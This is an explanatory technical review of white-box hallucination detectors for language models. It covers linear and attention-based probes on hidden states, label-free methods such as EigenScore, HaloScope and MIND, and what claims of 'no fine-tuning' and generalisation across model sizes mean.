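# Hallucination detectors that read a model's internal signals: whether they need fine-tuning, and how they fare across model sizes

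## What these detectors read and what the two questions ask

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write fluent answers that are wrong. Researchers call an answer a hallucination if it is false, or if the source supplied with the question does not support it. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, for example, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) describe a summary of a story in which a man buys his wife a Nubian goat. The summary adds that the Nubian goat is a British breed. This is true, but they count it as a hallucination because nothing in the story supports it.

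A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer, or each part of an answer, is to be a hallucination. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text, while white-box detectors use quantities computed inside the model, such as hidden states and attention patterns. Anyone who wants a white-box detector will want to know whether building it means altering the model, and whether it will still work if they switch to a larger or different model. Published answers are hard to compare because authors use "no fine-tuning" and "generalises across scale" to mean several different things.

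### Hidden states and attention

GPT, Gemini and Claude all use a design called the decoder-only transformer, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer a set of attention heads adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector, and a feed-forward network adds a further update computed from that one vector. For token *t* and layer *ℓ*:

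*h*(*t*, *ℓ*) = *h*(*t*, *ℓ* − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector *h*(*t*, *ℓ*) is the hidden state of token *t* after layer *ℓ*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the newest token's hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

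OPT-6.7B, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion weights, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 20-token answer therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, though the user sees only the 20 tokens. Because the model processes each token using everything before it, the hidden state at the end of an answer can carry information about the whole question and answer, which is why many detectors use that position.

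Attention weights come from an intermediate step. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for that token and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key, scales the results and applies softmax. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head mixes information from them in those proportions. A detector can use the weights to measure, for example, how much a summary draws on the source article and how much on the words the model has just written. This measure is imperfect because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute little.

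### Why look inside at all

Text-only detectors work on any model, including closed ones, but they often need extra calls to a judging model, searches for evidence or repeated sampling of the same answer. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that hidden states also offer features that a second model, shown only the question and the answer, could not obtain directly or efficiently.

Token probabilities take even less extra computation, since the model already produces them, but they depend on wording as well as truth, so a low probability doesn't necessarily signal doubt. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that OPT-6.7B gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than the true "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because the false one is shorter. Their classifier, which uses hidden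 states, put the chance of truth at 0.03 for the false sentence and 0.90 for the true one. However, it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which is true but oddly worded.

A more general reason to read the hidden state is that the model computes its token probabilities from the last one, which therefore contains all the information the probabilities hold about the answer and may contain more. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model was asked a mathematics question. The sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong, so a detector comparing their meanings would have found no sign of uncertainty, yet the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. But a detector still has to extract this information from thousands of numbers, which usually requires training data and always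 requires access to the model's internals. The makers of closed models do not offer that access.

### Scoring a detector

Most studies grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, and the answers at 0.7 and 0.4 outrank two each, so the hallucinated answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. Some studies instead report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC.

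AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses it to compare 22 detectors partly for this reason, and partly because it does not depend on how common hallucinations are in a dataset. A working detector also needs a threshold, and AUROC does not show where to set it. If all six scores in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.78, but a rule that flags every answer above 0.5 would flag nothing.

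Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. A linear probe, which passes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state through a logistic function, scored 0.87. Token-level entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound items, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones. On short trivia answers by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, entropy scored slightly higher than the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92.

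### Four meanings of "no fine-tuning"

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper is the usual starting point for this line of work. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, fed each to a language model and recorded the hidden state at the end of the sentence. They then trained a small neural network on these states to tell true statements from false ones, testing it each time on a topic absent from its training data. At the best of the five layers they tried, the network averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama-2-7B, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge the statements, with a few worked examples, gave 54%. Both models are now outdated, but the method was still among the strongest in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison. It is also a useful test case because it needs no fine-tuning in only one of the four senses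 of that phrase.

Azaria and Mitchell's detector needs no fine-tuning in the sense that *the model's weights stay frozen*. Their classifier needs access to the model, but it works on copies of the hidden states and so does not change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues also built a stronger detector that does not meet this definition, because it uses LoRA adapters, small sets of added trainable weights that change the model's computation and may change its answers. The method in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) is a borderline case because it leaves every weight alone but trains a few extra vectors and inserts them into the model's input. With five such vectors on Qwen3 8B, training for one dataset took about 85 minutes of GPU time, so a detector that keeps the model frozen is not necessarily quick to train.

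A stronger claim is that no correctness labels are needed. Azaria and Mitchell needed thousands, but these were fairly easy to produce, since most came from reference tables with the entries swapped to make false statements. Labels for text that a model writes itself take more work. Three people had to search the web to check each of 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Obeso and colleagues automated the job with Claude and web search, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Label-free detectors skip this step, for example by measuring how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers.

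Another possible claim is that *no threshold or layer has to be chosen per model*. The 2023 classifier does not meet this standard. Layer 20 worked best for OPT-6.7B and layer 16 for Llama-2-7B, but on sentences OPT-6.7B had written itself, the best layer was 28. With the natural cut-off of 0.5, the layer-28 classifier labelled 64% of those sentences correctly. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer also varies among newer models. Mrykhin and Malykh found that it was typically layer 19 of 28 in Qwen3 0.6B, 25 of 36 in the 8B model and 57 of 64 in the 32B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu avoided the search by fixing four depths, between 60% and 85% of the way up, for all twelve of their models before seeing results. Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty scores, even when computed without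 labels, typically need a calibrated threshold, and calibrating one against correctness requires some labelled answers.

The strongest claim is that *nothing is retrained when the model changes*. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate classifier for each of their two models, and this is still normal practice. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) assumes that each new model release requires a new probe and new labels. For a company that replaces its model every few months, whether the detector must be retrained may matter more than whether the model's weights stay frozen.

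### Three meanings of "across scale"

A model's size is its number of weights, so a 7B model has seven billion. The weakest claim about size is that *the method works when refitted on each model*. Wu and Wei tested this on 20 models from five families, from 0.5B to 72B, and trained new probes for every one. Each probe read hidden states only from its own model, so the results can show whether larger models give better probes, but not whether a probe from the 0.5B model would work on the 72B.

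Direct transfer would mean that a fitted probe works unchanged on another model's hidden states. Models of different sizes usually have hidden states of different lengths, so a probe with 4,096 weights cannot take in a vector of 8,192 numbers. Mapping both to a common length fixes that mismatch, but separately trained models need not store the same information in the same coordinates. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, trained a detector on one model's raw hidden states, applied it to another's, and got chance-level AUROC values of about 0.47 to 0.52 across five pairs of models.

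The remaining claim is that *an observer model of one size can judge answers written by a model of another*. The observer receives the question and answer as plain text and processes them as though it had written them, and a probe trained on the observer's hidden states gives the score. The model that wrote the answer can be closed because the method doesn't use its internals. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which tests such probes on Gemma-2 models of 2B and 9B, describes the compute needed to run the observer as significant, even though the probe itself is light. Belikova and Rykov add that the signal no longer comes from the model that wrote the answer, and they ask researchers to report this substitution openly.

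Obeso and colleagues tried observers on five models from 7B to 70B and found that AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a detector judged another model's answers. They describe this as strong cross-model generalisation. This does not contradict the chance-level results of Deng and colleagues, because each of Obeso and colleagues' detectors still read the model it was trained on. The detectors used LoRA adapters, which modified the observer but not the writing model, so "no fine-tuning" has to specify which model it refers to.

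Some experiments combine two of the claims. CH-Wang and colleagues collected answers written by Llama-2-13B, then trained new probes on the hidden states of the 7B and 70B versions as those models processed the same answers. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between sizes. This is evidence for both refitting and observing, but it doesn't test direct transfer because each size had its own probe.

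## Small classifiers trained on a frozen model

The usual way to build a white-box detector is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, without changing the language model. Azaria and Mitchell avoided fine-tuning partly because it can make a model worse at other tasks. They named their detector SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), and most later probes use the same design.

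A model's hidden state can indicate that a sentence is false even when the model has just written it. Azaria and Mitchell's explanation is that a model writes one token at a time and can't take any back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a likely opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings fit it. GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. By the full stop, the model has processed the entire claim, so its hidden state can hold information that was missing when it chose "smallest". The wording alone does not seem to reveal whether a sentence is true. When Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, it reached only 54% accuracy, against 71% with OPT-6.7B's hidden states.

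### Building a probe step by step

The first step is to collect answers. The model either reads prewritten correct and false answers (a teacher-forced benchmark), as OPT-6.7B did for most of the SAPLMA experiments, or writes its own (a live-generated benchmark). Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, used a live-generated benchmark for a detector they first named HALT. They took questions from four benchmarks, including the trivia collection TriviaQA, and had three models of 4B to 7B parameters write one answer to each question.

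To label the answers, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same. GPT-4o labelled 17,743 of Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA answers correct and 13,570 wrong. String matching would have been cheaper, but it rejects correct answers with unusual wording and can accept a wrong answer if the model mentions the right one while reasoning. The labels don't distinguish between causes of error. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect HALT to catch errors that come from missing knowledge, but not those that come from false training data or faulty reasoning.

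The third step is to run each question and answer through the frozen model once and save the hidden states. Saving one token's hidden states from every layer for each of 5,000 answers takes about 2.6 gigabytes, for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, at four bytes per number. Training uses only these saved hidden states, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

The builder then chooses a layer and a token position, and fits a logistic regression to the vectors found there:

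*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a single number, and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination. If *w* · *h* + *b* comes to 1.2, for example, *p* is 0.77. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The first term grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second, known as L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a few thousand answers. The recipe isn't specific to factual questions: *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) applies the same formula to tool calls, the requests a model sends to outside software, and trains one probe per layer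 to predict which calls are wrong.

At a hidden size of 4,096, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters: 4,096 weights (*w*) and one bias (*b*). An 8B model has about two million times as many. Developers often rescale each number in the hidden state before fitting the probe, but this adds no computation when the probe runs, because they can fold the rescaling into *w* and *b* afterwards. With the rescaling folded in, the probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) reduces to a single dot product, which takes under half a millisecond.

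Some probes are larger. SAPLMA's classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.1 million parameters. HALT's has between 3 and 37 million, depending on the version. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that HALT adds less than 0.1% to the computation the model uses for one token. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters, this fits the smallest versions, which are about 0.04% of the size of a 7B model, but the largest would add about 0.5%. Both amounts are far smaller than the computation needed to sample several extra answers.

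The last step is to choose a threshold, which depends on what happens to flagged answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA answers by HALT's score and discarded the least confident. Dropping 20% of them raised accuracy on the rest from 85.7% to 91.6%, and dropping 60% raised it to 97.7%. The starting figure seems inconsistent with their own label counts, which imply that the model got only 56.7% of these questions right. The results are therefore a better guide to the trade-off between accuracy and the share of answers kept than to the exact accuracy levels.

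### Which token, which layer and when

Most probes read the last token, though Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-last token of the finished answer. The main alternative is to pool several tokens into one vector. *Grounding Probes* averages the hidden states of the answer tokens and leaves out those of the source passage, because the passage tokens are the same whether the answer is faithful or unfaithful. Among the versions of HALT that compress the text to a single vector, reading the last token beat averaging and the other pooling methods by 1.1 to 2.3 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100).

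A probe can also learn which tokens to favour. In attention pooling, which CH-Wang and colleagues tried on answers, the probe multiplies each token's hidden state by an extra trainable vector *q*, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the hidden states. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, applied this to the prompt, before the model writes anything. With Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of short-answer questions, attention pooling scored 0.77 and a linear probe on averaged hidden states scored 0.59. The gap was usually smaller, and with Qwen2.5-3B on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, the linear probe scored slightly higher. The linear probe read averaged states from the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show how well a linear probe would do on the last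 token of a middle layer.

Middle layers usually work better than early or final ones. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that early layers extract low-level information from the text, while the last layer mainly predicts the next token. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the final layers discard signs of confidence that are unnecessary for choosing a word. HALT's accuracy on one benchmark peaked around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B.

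A detector can combine several layers instead of relying on one. CH-Wang and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one on the attention heads' output and one on the feed-forward network's, and fed all the predictions into a final logistic regression. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, propose a simpler method, LayerMix. It splits the training data into five parts, scores a probe for every layer by training on four parts and testing on the fifth, then averages the predictions of the probes from the five best layers. On prewritten answers, LayerMix reached an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.918 for the last. The middle layer is therefore a reasonable default for anyone who doesn't want to compare layers.

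Perhaps the most consequential choice is whether to read the model before or after it answers. HALT can work from the question alone, at the same time as the model starts writing. If the score is bad, the system can send the question to a stronger model without waiting for a wrong answer. Reading the answer too makes HALT more accurate, as these AUROC figures for Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Benchmark | Question only | Question and answer |
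|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| NQ-Open (Google search queries) | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional multiple choice) | 0.822 | 0.871 |
| WebQuestions | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues report each figure at the best layer for that combination, which may inflate all of them slightly. Using the answer helped in all twelve pairings of model and benchmark, but it does not always help in other studies. With Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best probe trained on the prompt scored 0.82, while their best probe trained on the answer scored 0.77.

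Reading only the question also makes a single label unreliable, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the fraction that were wrong. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or came close to it in both wording and meaning. If four of the ten are wrong, the target *y* is 0.4, and the training formula stays the same. Training on these fractions raised AUROC on SQuAD by between 0.005 and 0.048 across five models, but it requires generating and checking ten answers for every training question.

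### Why a simple probe can be enough

If a linear probe with 4,097 parameters does as well as a neural network with millions, the information it uses must have a simple form. Lee and colleagues tried to identify that form. They fed prewritten correct and false answers from three datasets to three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and studied the hidden state of the last token.

The mean shift, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the difference between the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers, μ₁, and that of the correct ones, μ₀. It is a single direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Scoring each answer by how far its hidden state lies along δ requires no fitting beyond computing these two averages. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

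| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, logistic regression with L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state, small neural network | 0.952 |
| Hidden state with the δ component removed | 0.499 |

One direction therefore gives most of the accuracy, although it accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states. A standard result in statistics explains why this favours simple probes. Suppose the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers form two bell-shaped clouds with different centres but the same shape, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. Then the log of the odds that an answer is a hallucination is

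log odds = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h* + constant

The squared terms in the two bell curves are identical and cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, which is what a linear probe computes. The best boundary between the clouds is therefore flat, and a neural network's ability to draw a curved one doesn't help. Real hidden states only approximate these assumptions. Lee and colleagues found that the two clouds vary by similar amounts along their main directions, but statistical tests rejected the bell shape in every case.

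The formula also shows why δ alone isn't the best probe. The factor Σ⁻¹ corrects for noise that coordinates share. A coordinate with the same average for correct and false answers can still help if its noise tracks that of a more informative coordinate, because subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. But Σ is hard to estimate, because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries at a hidden size of 4,096 and the smallest dataset had 4,135 examples. When Lee and colleagues used a method designed to estimate Σ from limited data, AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap to the best linear probe. They conclude that elaborate detectors mostly struggle with this estimation problem, and that L2 regularisation handles it well enough. None of the twelve more complicated designs they tested did better.

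The drop to 0.499 when they removed δ was close to inevitable, because once the two averages coincide, they coincide along every direction, leaving a linear classifier almost nothing to use. The neural network is better evidence, because it could also have used differences in shape, yet it gained at most 0.001 on any of the nine combinations. Lee and colleagues also moved Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along δ while it answered multiple-choice questions. Pushing them towards the hallucinated side made the answers less truthful, and removing the δ component made the answers more truthful, which suggests that the direction is more than a by-product of style or length.

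All of this concerns prewritten answers, where the case for simple probes is strongest. In a small trial with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself, the δ from prewritten answers scored 0.477, no better than chance. The model's own answers had a different mean shift, almost at right angles to the first (cosine −0.095). Lee and colleagues also cite work on free-form text in which small neural networks beat linear probes. HALT's best version, which reads all the question tokens, was 0.8 points better than its best single-vector version.

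### Probes on compressed models

Many people who run open models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16. This slightly changes the weights, and therefore the hidden states a probe reads. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested probes on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models read prewritten answers or claims from four datasets of up to 400 items each.

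Linear probes scored between 0.904 and 0.915 on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and between 0.921 and 0.960 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. On the other two datasets they scored at least 0.997. Neural networks improved on these scores by no more than 0.01. The best layers on the three natural-language datasets were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen, and Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower scores by at most 0.02. With only about 80 test items per dataset, reporting the best layer can raise the scores a little. The near-perfect scores also reflect easy test material as much as the quality of the probes.

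A probe with a near-perfect AUROC still needs a well-chosen threshold. On simple statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, but it classified only 93% of them correctly at the default threshold of 0.5.

Aiersilan did not run the same probes on the original 16-bit models, so the study can't show how much quantization reduces the probes' performance. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared probes on the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked both versions to judge true and false statements on six topics, trained logistic regressions on the hidden state just before the model's verdict, and tested each on a topic absent from its training data. Probe accuracy by layer was nearly identical in the two versions, rising steeply towards the middle layers and levelling off close to 100%.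 It stayed that high when the prompt told the model to lie, although the model's own verdicts often became wrong. This is good evidence that a probe trained on a 4-bit model can match one trained on the original. Neither study tested whether a probe trained on the original still works after quantization.

### Reading attention instead of hidden states

Attention weights offer a smaller set of numbers to train on. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measures how far each attention head is from spreading its attention evenly. If a head gives weights *P*(1), …, *P*(*T*) to *T* tokens, an even spread would give each token 1/*T*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, then simplifies:

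Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / (1/*T*)] = log *T* − *H*(*P*)

where *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) is the entropy of the weights. For a head with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on three tokens, log *T* is 1.10 and the entropy is 0.83, so the divergence is 0.27. An even spread would give 0, and a head that put all its weight on one token would give 1.10.

Van Dijk computes this for every head at every token of the answer, then averages over the tokens to get one number per head. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each answer gives 1,024 numbers. Van Dijk trains a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which in effect selects a subset of heads.

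The tests covered only Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, so they give no evidence about larger models. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with answers graded by string matching, AUROC was 0.835 to 0.846. Van Dijk reports identical TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral on all three measures, including the margins of error, which may be a copying mistake. AUROC was about 0.9 on TruthfulQA and 0.8 on HotpotQA, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K it ranged from 0.77 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. For comparison, van Dijk quotes another group's hidden-state probe on Llama-3.2-3B, which scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.850) and lower on TruthfulQA (0.823), though differences in setup could easily explain these gaps.

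The meaning of the attention patterns is less clear. The most extreme cases of focused attention were more common in wrong answers, although the intuition behind the method is that a model with reliable knowledge focuses on the relevant tokens, while an uncertain one spreads its attention. The signal also doesn't depend on a few special heads, since removing the 50 with the largest weights slightly improved AUROC on TriviaQA. Length may explain some of the result, because log *T* grows with the text, but not most of it. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.36, which becomes 0.64 if longer answers count as more suspect.

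### What stays frozen and what still needs fitting

All these detectors meet the first of the four claims about fine-tuning, because they leave the language model's weights unchanged. None meets the second, because all are trained on answers labelled right or wrong. There has been some progress on the third. LayerMix chooses layers automatically, though it needs labels to do so, and van Dijk's probe avoids the choice by reading every layer. Both still need a threshold to work as detectors.

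None of these methods meets the fourth claim, that nothing needs retraining when the model changes. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every model and dataset, and van Dijk found that no attention head was selected in all three models. Training is rarely the obstacle. LayerMix takes about 35 seconds to score the layers and fit its probes on 5,000 examples. Labeling usually takes more work. If the new model writes its own answers, they have to be checked again, but prewritten answers keep their labels.

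## Detectors that use no correctness labels

Several methods avoid this checking by using substitutes for correctness labels. EigenScore measures how much a model's answers to one question differ from each other. HaloScope looks for a pattern in a pool of unchecked answers. Three other methods train an ordinary probe on labels produced by software.

A detector that uses no correctness labels may still need training, because a method can train a classifier without anyone checking an answer. Conversely, TruthV, which its developers call training-free, trains no classifier but uses labelled examples. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and marks whether each needs no training, some calibration or fitting, or supervised training.

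### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model that knows an answer tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure this disagreement in the hidden states. To compute their EigenScore, they sample *K* answers to the same question (normally ten) and take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer. They subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then take the dot product of every pair of vectors. This gives a *K* × *K* matrix *C*, which they call the covariance matrix. The score is

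*E* = (1/*K*) log det(*C* + α*I*) = (1/*K*) (log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

where *I* is the identity matrix and the λs are the eigenvalues of *C* + α*I*. The small constant α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical.

With only two answers, the eigenvalues of *C* can be worked out by hand. If both centred vectors have length 1 and their dot product is *c*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *c* and 1 − *c*. The determinant is their product, 1 − *c*², which equals the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. This parallelogram is a line when the answers are identical (*c* = 1) and a square when they are unrelated (*c* = 0). The scores below use base-10 logarithms, which match the values that Chen and colleagues report.

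| The two answers | *c* | Eigenvalues after adding α | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 2.001 and 0.001 | −1.35 |
| Similar | 0.9 | 1.901 and 0.101 | −0.36 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

A higher score therefore means more disagreement. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who said "I will not go quietly into the night", its answers included Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley and Robin Williams. The score of −1.61 was above their threshold of −1.74, so the detector correctly flagged the answer. But measures of disagreement can't distinguish a mistake the model repeats from a correct answer it repeats. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model named the Detroit Red Wings every time instead of the Montreal Canadiens, and the score was −2.63. The score was exactly the same when the model repeated "electors", the correct name for the princes who chose the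 Holy Roman emperor.

Chen and colleagues also clip extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer during generation to reduce repeated mistakes. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points (on a scale of 100) across two models and two datasets. Clipping leaves the weights unchanged but can change the answers, so this version does more than observe the model.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question sets with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, and report AUROC values of 0.765 to 0.838. EigenScore beat their baselines on three of the sets. Perplexity did slightly better on TriviaQA, where most answers are only a word or two long. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are according to the model's own predictions, and it requires only one answer.

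EigenScore has no classifier to train, but the model has to write ten extra answers to every question. Generating them together takes less time than ten separate runs, and the formula and the clipping take only about 0.06 seconds in total. Accuracy kept improving up to about 15 answers, so generating fewer saves time but lowers accuracy.

### Patterns in a pool of unchecked answers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, avoid repeated sampling by doing the extra work before the detector goes into use. They start with a pool of questions and answers that nobody has checked, such as a chatbot might accumulate in normal use. They record the hidden state of each answer's last token and subtract the pool's average, leaving a vector *f*. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on along which the answers vary most, each with a singular value σ that reflects the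 amount of variation. Each answer gets the score

ζ = (1/*k*) [σ₁(*f* · *v*₁)² + … + σ_k(*f* · *v_k*)²]

If two directions have singular values of 10 and 4, an answer that lies 3 units along the first and 1 along the second scores (10 × 9 + 4 × 1)/2 = 47, while one that lies 1 unit along each scores 7. Because the formula squares the distances, an answer at −3 along a direction scores the same as one at 3. Du and colleagues label answers above a threshold *T* as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, then train a small neural network on these provisional labels. The trained detector takes a single answer and outputs a truthfulness score.

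The method assumes that most answers are truthful and that hallucinated ones lie unusually far from the centre. But the decomposition does not take truth into account, so the largest differences between answers could come from their topic or length. The mean shift that Lee and colleagues measured made up less than 3% of the variation, so the top few directions may have little to do with hallucination.

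The labels HaloScope does use are therefore important, though it needs far fewer than an ordinary probe. Du and colleagues use 100 labelled pairs from each dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions *k* and the threshold *T*, which lets them find settings where the assumption holds. For TruthfulQA, the unlabelled pool contained only 512 answers, about five for every labelled one.

Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B-Chat, close to the 0.810 they got by training on true labels. With the same model, they report 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on the conversational questions of CoQA and 0.940 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading comprehension set. The TruthfulQA result comes from about 200 test questions and looks noisy. The AUROC was 0.730 with a pool of 400 answers, 0.755 with 500 and 0.786 with the full 512. The last 12 answers are unlikely to have improved the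 detector by 0.031, so the small gap to the supervised version doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Du and colleagues also retested EigenScore. On CoQA with OPT-6.7B, it scored 0.602, far below the 0.765 its developers had reported. The two groups used different rules to decide which answers were correct, and this choice can change scores considerably. On TruthfulQA, Du and colleagues compared answers with the references using BLEURT, a trained similarity measure, and then using ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences. The switch raised EigenScore from 0.519 to 0.673 and lowered HaloScope from 0.786 to 0.742. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better, even when the model and dataset are the same.

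### Labels that software can produce

#### Comparing the model with Wikipedia

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIND, a method that gets its labels from Wikipedia articles. It cuts an article just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the model continue to the end of the sentence. MIND labels the continuation correct if it begins with the original entity, and a hallucination if the entity appears nowhere in it. A small neural network then learns to predict these labels from the last token's hidden state in the final layer.

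Suppose an article says "The engineer was John Roebling" and is cut off just before the name. A model that continues with "Gustave Eiffel" is correctly labeled as hallucinating. But "a German immigrant" would get the same label even if it were true, and "John Roebling, who died in 1950" would count as correct even if the year were wrong. The labels are easy to produce but noisy. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, the classifier matched them on about 72% of new examples.

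Su and colleagues tested MIND on about 3,400 sentences generated by six models with 6B to 40B parameters, keeping only sentences on which two human annotators agreed. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers. Su and colleagues also report an "AUC" of 0.60 to 0.88 for MIND, but this may not be AUROC. Several other detectors scored around 0.3 on one model, far below chance for AUROC, and scores tended to be higher for models that made fewer errors. These patterns would both fit the area under a precision–recall curve, another common measure.

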